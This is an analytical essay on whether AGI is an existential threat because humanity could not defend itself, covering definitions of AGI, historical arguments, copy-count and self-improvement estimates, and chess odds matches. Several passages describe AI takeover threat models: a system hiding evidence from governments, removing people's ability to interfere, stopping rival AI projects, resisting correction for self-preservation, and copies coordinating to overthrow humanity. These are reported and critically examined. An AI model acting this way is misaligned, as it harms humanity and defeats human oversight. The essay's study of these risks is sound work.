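# Whether AGI is an existential threat because humans could not defend themselves against it

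## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at least as well as humans across most cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies say they aim to build one. Scientists and philosophers have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about whether people could stay in charge of such a machine. One argument that they could not, and that humanity's survival is therefore at stake, rests on the observation that the weaker side in a conflict loses. It is called the defencelessness argument here.

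A newcomer usually hears it in a few sentences. Machines will one day be better than people at everything that takes thought. Nobody can lock up, outwit or fight off an opponent who is better at everything. Once such machines exist, then, humanity will survive only for as long as they allow it. In steps, the reasoning looks like this:

1. AGI exceeds human capabilities.
2. A party cannot defend itself against one whose capabilities exceed its own.
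3. So humanity could neither contain nor resist AGI if it acted against us.
4. A system that humanity could neither contain nor resist is an existential threat.

Conclusion: AGI is an existential threat.

Line (3) is supposed to follow from (1) and (2), and the conclusion from (3) and (4), so only (1), (2) and (4) need support of their own.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AGI need only match people, and writers differ over which people and which tasks. *Containment* means limiting what a system can affect before it does harm. *Resistance* means stopping, limiting or outlasting a system that is already acting against human interests. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intended, and it does not require hostility.

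An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate treat "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms, and proposed keeping "existential" mainly for extinction. The choice of definition affects premise (4), because humanity surviving for ever under a machine's control might count as an existential catastrophe on the wider definition but would not on the narrower one.

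### Whether the argument is valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Whether this one is valid depends on what "exceeds" means in each premise, as a similar argument about a locksmith shows. The locksmith's abilities exceed a householder's, since he can open in a minute a door that she couldn't open in an afternoon. Nobody can keep out an intruder whose abilities exceed their own. Therefore, she could not keep the locksmith out. Both premises sound true, but the first compares two people's skill with locks, while the second is plausible only if it compares what an intruder can do with everything that protects the house, including the dog, the alarm, the neighbours and the police. These could keep the locksmith out even if he is far better with locks than the householder.

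The same mistake is easy to make with AGI. If C(T, x) is how capable x is at task T, the definition of AGI guarantees only that C(T, AGI) is at least equal to C(T, a human) for most cognitive tasks. Premise (2) needs C(D, AGI) to be greater than C(D, humanity), where D is the contest over whether the system gets its way. That contest is partly physical, and humanity can use armies, courts, other machines and its control of the power supply. Getting from the first statement to the second requires going from "at least equal" to "greater", from most cognitive tasks to one particular contest, and from a single human to all of humanity. Each step could hold, but none follows from the definition. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives an extreme case in response to a related argument, which is that a pocket calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but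 doesn't dominate anyone.

Suppose the householder finds that the locksmith really could get past everything, including the dog and the police. She has still learned only that he would get in *if he tried*. Plenty of people live within reach of somebody like that and sleep well, because he has no wish to rob them. Premise (3) is also conditional. It describes what would happen if AGI acted against us, but the conclusion leaves out the "if".

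How much this matters depends on what "threat" means. In one sense, the locksmith is a threat whatever his intentions, because he could rob her whenever he liked. In that sense, premise (4) is close to a definition, and the conclusion is only that AGI could destroy humanity if it tried. But people who call AGI an existential threat generally mean that catastrophe is likely enough to justify trying to prevent it. To support that claim, the argument needs a further premise about how likely the system is to act against human interests, which (1) to (4) do not address.

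A defender of the argument can reply that people have reason to worry about being defenceless even before they identify anyone with a motive to attack. Someone who could never again lock her door would have reason to worry before any particular burglar turned up. That is fair, and it is why defencelessness deserves attention by itself. But she worries because she already knows that some strangers steal, whereas it is disputed whether AGI would try to harm humans.

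### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument in a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. The talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing 1951), supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. They would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). This amounts to premise (1) and a bold form of (3), with little explanation of why better thinking should bring control.

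Turing did not always put it so strongly. In *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he considered that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The first suggestion for containing a superior machine is therefore about as old as the worry about one. Turing thought the species would feel greatly humbled even if people could do this.

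The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for premise (1) in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". His definition compares the machine with any single person, not with humanity acting together, so this early version of the argument already lacked a step from surpassing any one person to surpassing all of them together.

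Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out this condition. The condition changes the sense a good deal, because on Good's account people would have to learn from the machine itself how to control it. Good had opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but in a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". His reason was international competition rather than the machines' superior ability. He thought competition would keep people from preventing a takeover. This supports premise (3) in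 a different way, because it would leave humanity undefended even if the means of defence existed.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had not taken his argument far enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay republished by The Decoder, he argued that the kind of machine Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This comparison supports premise (2), but only by analogy. Later authors have made similar comparisons with gorillas.

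Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed these remarks into a book-length argument. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it shape the whole future. This gives a reason for premise (3). He also defended two theses about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including their own survival and more resources. Bostrom needed these theses, which address the "if" in premise (3), because a decisive advantage alone would not establish his conclusion.

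Other reconstructions of the argument also put ability and goals in separate premises. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a formal map of the book's central argument, includes a premise that the system has the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on earth, including humans, under its control. Betz thus states the system's physical power explicitly rather than leaving it to be inferred from intelligence. In a critic's version, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, one premise is that the superintelligence captures most of the resources of the accessible universe, and another is that it uses them in ways that conflict with human values. The Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) is more hopeful than the popular argument in one respect, noting that humans "get to make the first move" because they decide what to build and how.

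Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, discusses the goals of AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. A machine that faithfully pursued a badly stated objective could do terrible damage without malice. Russell also gave one of the best-known illustrations of premise (2). No human can now beat a good chess program, even on a laptop, and he asks his audience to imagine the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines will one day make better moves than humans. It is doubtful how far the analogy holds, since chess players start with equal pieces and have only one way to win.

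The most forceful recent statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Instrumental Convergence*, a chapter of the book's online supplement, describes a system that intends to spread its infrastructure and must at some point remove people's ability to interfere. Until then, it has an incentive to hide any evidence that might lead a government to act against it. It also has reason to stop other projects, including its own developer's, from building AI systems that could compete with it. These incentives strengthen premise (3), because people cannot resist such a system if they have not noticed what it is doing.

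MIRI's own manifesto, *The Problem*, separates motive from ability more explicitly than any of the earlier texts. It defends two claims, that a misaligned superintelligence will be motivated to disempower and wipe out humanity, and that it "will be able to destroy us". To support the second, it estimates that humanity would face at least the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. A week of such work comes to roughly two hundred years. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up in proportion, so the two hundred years measure thinking time more than finished technology.

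MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". This removes the ambiguity in "exceeds" and makes premise (2) hard to deny, because a system ahead of humanity in military capacity is ahead in the contest that premise (2) is about. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise (1), since the definition does not show that such a system is coming. MIRI also does not treat containment as strictly impossible. Developers could make a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection or human contact, but it would then be useless, and people build AI to use it. For MIRI, "could not contain" in premise (3) is therefore closer to "will not contain, given what they want it for".

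Swoboda and colleagues summarise the standard case in five steps: (1) people cannot specify precisely what they want; (2) the system will adopt instrumental goals such as self-preservation; (3) its intelligence may grow explosively; (4) it will resist when people try to correct it; and (5) by then its superiority will make it virtually impossible for them to regain control. The popular version of the argument keeps only the third and fifth steps, which concern the capability gap and its consequences. It omits the other three, which explain why the system would come into conflict with people.

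According to some arguments, humans could lose control of the future to AI without a fight. In one that AI Impacts calls "loss of control via inferiority", people hand over most decisions to AI systems because the systems decide more competently, and the systems' skill lets them take over further decisions that nobody meant to give them. AI Impacts also records the objection that owning software far superior to oneself has not generally disempowered anyone.

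### AGI or superintelligence

Most of these writers are discussing machines far beyond human ability, not AGI. Russell is a partial exception, having told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that achieving AGI would itself present potential catastrophic risks, up to and including extinction. The others need a further argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence, usually Good's intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Premise (2) requires this comparison with humanity as a whole, but they applied it to the later systems, not the human-level ones.

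The speed of the transition from human-level to vastly superior AI matters to the argument. After MIRI reposted its manifesto, *The Problem*, to the forum LessWrong in August 2025, one commenter objected that it relied on a very fast transition. If AI systems about as good as people existed for several years first, vastly superior ones would arrive in a world already full of capable AI. The commenter estimated that a three-year window of this kind would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. A defender of the text answered with the analogy of a dragon growing up inside a city. What its keepers learn while it is young and harmless has to work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down, and it makes little difference whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. The objector agreed that no plan removes this risk but denied that failure was therefore probable, since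 a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The objector has the stronger case on this point. Slow growth does not make the last step safe, but the argument should account for the years in which people would be preparing.

Each of the four premises leaves questions open. For (1), the questions are which humans a system must exceed, at which tasks, and whether any system already does. For (2), they are how large a lead must be before the weaker side loses, and how a lead in thinking becomes power over people and things. Premise (3) depends on whether a less capable party can contain a more capable one, what people could still do if containment failed, and whether other AI systems could defend them. For (4), as in the locksmith example, the question is what would have to be true, besides defencelessness, for catastrophe to be likely.

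## What it means for AGI to exceed human limits

Whether AGI exceeds human capabilities, as premise (1) claims, depends on which humans it is compared with. Premise (2) requires a comparison with humanity as a whole, but most definitions of AGI use a standard that is easier to meet.

### Which humans a system must exceed

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter, though its newer principles dwell less on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, defined superintelligence in a petition to prohibit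 its development, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defined both AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to study how AGI might lead to ASI. Most of Genewein's group, like most of Morris's, work at Google DeepMind.

| Definition | What the system must do | Whom it must match or exceed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Reach the median human level on most cognitive tasks | One typical person |
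| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | One well-educated person |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | The typical person who has each skill |
| AGI, OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Unstated |
| Superintelligence, Morris and colleagues | Outperform 100% of humans on a wide range of tasks | The best expert at each task |
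| Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | At least the best expert at each task |
| Superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | Outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks | The best groups humanity could organise |

None of the definitions of AGI requires a system to exceed humanity working together. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly measure what educated individuals can often do, not their combined knowledge and skills. OpenAI does not specify which humans it means. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's wording best fits their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but even that level compares the system with individuals.

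The "Competent" level is higher than it sounds. Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. A system at the 50th percentile on most tasks would match the average translator, programmer and tax adviser, among others. No single person has all these skills, but humanity as a whole does, and the better half of each profession would outperform the system.

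The petition's "all humans" could mean each human separately or all of them combined. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that a cluster of AIs "smarter than all of humanity together, than all 8 billion of us" would "certainly count". That leaves open whether something less would count too. The Institute's announcement of the petition, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses a looser wording, in which superintelligence has to outperform all humans only at "most" cognitive tasks.

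Only Genewein and colleagues explicitly compare a superintelligence with a group of humans. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the group to 2010 technology because people with today's technology might build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

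Definitions of AGI vary, which creates a dilemma for the argument that humans could not defend themselves against it. If AGI means a system as capable as a typical or well-educated person, the definition does not imply a capability gap, because one more educated adult is no match for billions of people. If AGI means a system far beyond human ability, the gap is part of the definition, and the open question is whether and when anyone will build such a system.

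The argument that AGI is an existential threat can appear to work if "AGI" changes meaning partway through. Forecasts about human-level AI then support the claim that AGI is coming, while a definition of superintelligence supports the claim that nobody could resist it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) says that writers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Four Phases of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, traces some of the confusion to the phrase "as well or better than humans", which has no upper limit and so covers everything from an advanced chatbot to a machine beyond human understanding.

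### Human-level systems in large numbers

Even under the modest definition of AGI, a defender of the argument can claim that humanity would be outmatched, because there could be so many human-level systems. Holden Karnofsky made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumed an AI that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and nothing more.

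His calculation depends on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. A company that has just finished training a system therefore has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Karnofsky based his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumed that training the system would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

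10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky said this would be over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he put at about five billion.

The inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate, the same calculation gives about 30 million copies. He anticipated this objection and wrote that using her central assumptions throughout would make the number larger, since they also put the computing power needed for training higher. More recently, Genewein and colleagues have suggested that very capable systems may need much more computing power for each task,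 particularly in contests such as cyber-defence, where both sides have reason to use as much as they can.

An error of this size would matter less if the number of copies kept growing. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate growth from past trends. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year. On that trend, an estimate ten times too high would be right a year later. After ten years, there would be ten billion copies for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They don't claim that the trend will last that long, and some of the extra computing power would go to larger models or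 to research.

Digital systems would have other advantages besides numbers. A firm that needs a thousand more engineers must find and train them, whereas the owner of an AI system can copy one that has already learned the job, including everything in its memory. Copies can share what they learn in bulk, and they think faster on faster computers. Genewein and colleagues point out that these advantages all grow with computing power, while people gain much less from faster computers. The physical world limits both AI systems and people, because crops, clinical trials and factories take time however fast anyone thinks.

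Karnofsky's most important assumption, however, is that the copies would coordinate. Three hundred million workers are about 6% of the human workforce, and that many people with no common purpose would not be a threat. He asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans consistently build AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later posts. A footnote suggests that the copies could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. Email would let them communicate but would not by itself give them a common purpose, since several billion people can already email one another and rarely agree.

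Copies of one system might find agreement easier because they share the same design and training. Genewein and colleagues can imagine vast collectives of nearly identical systems that cooperate extremely closely, but they can equally imagine very diverse systems that organise themselves through competition, as firms do in a market. Even identical copies can work against each other if their tasks conflict, as when two companies sue one another and each uses a copy of the same AI as its lawyer. Whether the copies would ever put a common goal ahead of their separate tasks depends on what they learned in training, and Karnofsky's calculation doesn't address this.

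The calculation weakens one side of the dilemma by showing that AI systems could outmatch humanity even if none of them were more intelligent than a person. But it replaces the assumption of superior intelligence with the assumption that the systems share a purpose. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, the two assumptions are nearly equivalent, because a single superintelligence can consist of millions of copies. Three hundred million AGIs that acted as one might well qualify as a superintelligence.

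### Uneven abilities

AI systems are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, a pattern researchers call "jagged", so "human-level" is not a single point on a scale. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this unevenness by scoring AI models in ten areas of cognition, each worth up to ten percentage points. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 10 in mathematics, 10 in reading and writing, 7 in reasoning on unfamiliar problems, 4 in visual processing and 0 in storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4 two years earlier.

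Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. They say a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also describe how developers use a model's strengths to work around its weaknesses, such as by giving a model with no lasting memory a huge amount of text to read before each task. In their view, such workarounds are brittle and make systems look more general than they are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires them to match such an adult across the whole range of abilities.

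A year later the high points are much higher. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of frontier systems, many of them from the developers' own reports:

- In mathematics, OpenAI reported a proof about the equations of fluid flow, showing that with an external force a solution can break down in finite time. It also published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them written so that a computer could check each step.
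- In software, an AI system translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.
- In computer science, AI systems found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is a basic operation in most scientific computing.

AI research allows a direct comparison between AI models and human experts. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the system cards, or technical safety reports, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On tasks that involve making something run better or faster, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them.

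The same system cards report low success rates on complex debugging, or finding out why something has gone wrong. Both models date from earlier in 2026, so newer ones may do better. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study by Trehan and Chopra (2026) that found a range of weaknesses in how AI carries out research projects and in its "taste", meaning its judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, so the evidence on taste is mixed. Genewein and colleagues name three more general limitations of current models, which struggle to learn continually from experience, handle very long tasks and plan robustly.

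AI's performance in mathematics may lead someone to conclude that machines have overtaken people, but its memory and planning may lead them to agree with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who told CBS News in September 2026 that current systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". The two views are compatible because Mitchell was speaking of general capabilities. The argument that humans could not defend themselves depends less on AI's average ability across all tasks than on the abilities that would decide a conflict between AI and people. A long conflict would probably depend heavily on planning, learning from setbacks and diagnosing unexpected failures, which are among the weaker areas of current systems.

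The unevenness of AI abilities also supports the argument that humans could not defend themselves against AGI. Current models are already superhuman in many respects and fall short of AGI because they are not general enough. Genewein and colleagues infer that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, since its mathematics and programming will be far above the human median by the time its memory and planning reach it. The kind of merely human-level system Karnofsky imagined may therefore never exist. The definition of AGI still does not require it to exceed human abilities, but the way developers are approaching AGI will probably produce a system that does, at least at some tasks.

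Second, a dangerous system need not be an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI that could run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or engineer a pandemic might arrive before or after AGI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could lose adequate control of systems that don't surpass them in every domain, if the systems are numerous enough or are in charge of important decisions. This is plausible, and it means that a low overall score doesn't guarantee safety. But they also insist that each step from inadequate control to extinction needs its own evidence.

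### How long a system might stay near human level

If AI went from human level to superintelligence within months, the second half of the dilemma would be much weaker, because a forecast of AGI would also roughly be a forecast of superintelligence. The usual reason to expect such a fast transition is Good's intelligence explosion, which requires AI to speed up AI research. There is now some evidence on how much it has done so.

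Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, who report that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a productivity gain of roughly four times, based on the staff's own estimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

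Code is only part of research, so an engineer who merges eight times as much of it has not necessarily made eight times as many discoveries. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and the companies have commercial reasons to believe in their products. Cunningham and colleagues find the sizes of the gains hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

Faster research would not be enough for an explosion in any case. Good thought that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not. Each discovery can make the next one harder to find, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI progress would accelerate without additional people or hardware only if the help that better AI gives to research outweighed this growing difficulty.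 In their model the condition is roughly that three quantities multiply to more than one:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

Whether AI can speed up its own improvement depends on the product of three quantities. The first, the return to research, is how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If the product is above one, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, but if it is below one, each round leads to a smaller one and progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

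Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Existing estimates imply that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. If algorithms improve at the same rate as research effort grows, the return to research is one, and each point must raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for the product to reach one. Cunningham and colleagues report the same threshold. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is about 9% per point, which gives a product of about 0.6 if the return to research is again one.

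They therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by its own power, but that the feedback has been strengthening and could soon cross the threshold. The 9% estimate depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it is no more reliable than those reports. If the engineers exaggerate, the true figure is even lower. The model also depends on how much the companies spend on running AI for their own research, which nobody outside them knows. The result is stronger evidence against an explosion in progress today than against one in two years.

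AI research also has bottlenecks that cleverer software alone would not remove. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If research needs that much experimentation, a shortage of chips could still slow a laboratory with many AI systems doing research. Human judgement could also be a bottleneck while AI remains weak at some parts of the work. However, more capable AI could earn the money to buy more chips, and it might find ways to learn more from each experiment.

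AI could exceed human level even without an intelligence explosion. Companies are still adding hardware and researchers, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power is growing tenfold each year, not counting any future speed-up from AI doing the research. They think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts the abilities of large groups of systems. Human intelligence is not a natural stopping point for a computer. But they allow that returns might diminish somewhere above that level, or that the current approach might reach its limits by the end of the decade, and they decline to say how long the transition would take.

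Other forecasters give widely differing dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, according to CBS News. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to comprehensively match human skills, let alone exceed them. On present evidence, a human-level stage lasting several years seems more likely than one lasting a few weeks, because the measured feedback is below the threshold and experiments take time. A stage lasting many decades would require the growth in computing power or its benefits to fall off sharply, which is possible but has not yet happened.

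Even a real acceleration in AI progress might be too narrow to leave humans defenceless. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI to improve AI from the broader ones that most of the economy depends on. Writing faster code for training a model gives immediate, measurable feedback, so a system can practise it millions of times, which is not true of negotiating a treaty or running a supply chain. AI could therefore become far better than people at designing AI while its broader abilities, which it would also need in a conflict with humanity, grew much more slowly.

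## How large a skill gap must be before the weaker side loses

Premise (2), that a party cannot defend itself against a more capable one, leaves out how large the difference in capability must be. Taken literally, the premise is false, since slightly weaker teams and armies often win. It is defensible only if the gap is large enough to outweigh all of the weaker side's advantages. Chess is useful for studying how large that gap must be, because it has had numerical skill ratings for decades and players sometimes give up pieces to make a game fair.

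An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the score each should expect. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 50 points gives 0.57, barely better than a coin toss. Larger leads matter far more:

- 400 points: 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91
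- 800 points: 1 / (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99
- 1,200 points: 1 / (1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999

Each additional 400 rating points between two players cuts the weaker player's expected score to roughly a tenth of what it was, so someone 1,200 points behind can expect to score about one point in a thousand games. Premise (2) is nearly true of chess when the gap is that large. But the formula applies to games in which both sides start with the same pieces, and AGI and humanity would not start with equal resources. There are about eight billion people, and they hold nearly all the weapons, factories and power stations.

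### Giving the weaker player extra pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program. Its developers have built versions that play at "odds", meaning they start without one of their own pieces, and many grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) have tried to beat them. In the table below, "3 min + 2 s" means a player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with every move.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's thinking time | Score (Leela first) |
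|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Several fast speeds | 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Several fast speeds | 9½–4½ |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 3½–4½ |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 8½–½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
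| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Navara beat a general-purpose version of the engine. By the end of that year the developers had trained a network specially for odds games, and Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, lost at the same handicap, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Lenderman's match was unofficial, but according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), no grandmaster had yet lost an official match at knight odds at that speed. A knight was enough of a head start only until the engine improved.

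Thinking time changed the results as much as the pieces did. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reported Benjamin's practice results in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024). At knight odds, with ten minutes a game plus three seconds a move, Benjamin lost 62 games, drew 14 and won one. In the match he had about seven times as long to think and won narrowly, with two wins, five draws and a loss. Kaufman gave that result in the same forum thread, along with Caruana's heavy defeat in fast games. Caruana lost even though he was then second in the world rankings, while Benjamin, at 60, was some way below his peak. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an older post by the engine's developers, explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one who has given up the piece.

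The Jerusalem games allow a rough estimate of how much extra thinking time helps the human. Leela played without a rook against players whose average rating was 2166 and scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares this with fast games at the same handicap against players from the world's top 50, in which Leela performed at 2909, almost 600 points higher. The formula predicts that a player 600 points behind scores about 3%, so having an hour or two instead of a few minutes helped the human roughly as much as a rating gain that would raise that player's score from 3% to 50%. The comparison is loose because the opponents were different people, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the choice of opponents.

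So resources can make up for a large gap in skill, and premise (2) cannot be a general law about contests between unequal parties. But the head start has to be larger than most people would guess. In May 2025 Nakamura scored two points out of sixteen against Leela at knight odds. That was better than his peers, since *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) puts the earlier score of top-50 players at 4% over 80 games, with no wins. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura then expected an extra rook to help more than it did, and was surprised to lose that match too. When Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead with a queen against a knight, titled players needed more than 400 games at the slower speed before Xiong won the prize. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes how Leela steered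 towards blocked positions in which people could see no way to win without giving material back.

Extra material also helps little if a player handles it badly. In Jerusalem, every human who won a game scored at least 97% for accuracy, as measured by another chess engine, while some who lost scored 90–92%. The engine usually kept the position complicated, reduced its deficit gradually and waited for one serious error. Most of the human wins came from simplifying the position until the extra rook decided the game. If that carries over to a conflict with AI, humanity's numbers and weapons would help most if people used them early and straightforwardly, and much less if people spent months disputing whether anything was wrong.

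Unlike the prize-hunters, humanity would have the advantage of not needing to win. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually allowed the position to repeat when it was still far behind. Benjamin lost only one of his eight games. For people defending themselves against an AI system, a stand-off in which nobody takes over would be a good result. But a stand-off, unlike a drawn chess game, has to last, and the system may be improving in the meantime.

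### Where chess misleads

Chess probably exaggerates how reliably skill decides a real conflict. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change and there is no chance involved. If a coin toss settled half of all games, a player with a 1,200-point lead would score 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75 instead of 0.999, and further study could not raise the score above 0.75. Wars involve a good deal of luck and hidden information. The rules of chess also forbid the weaker player to get help. Kaufman would have refused the prize to anyone he suspected of consulting an engine, whereas people in a conflict with an AI system would consult any machine they trusted.

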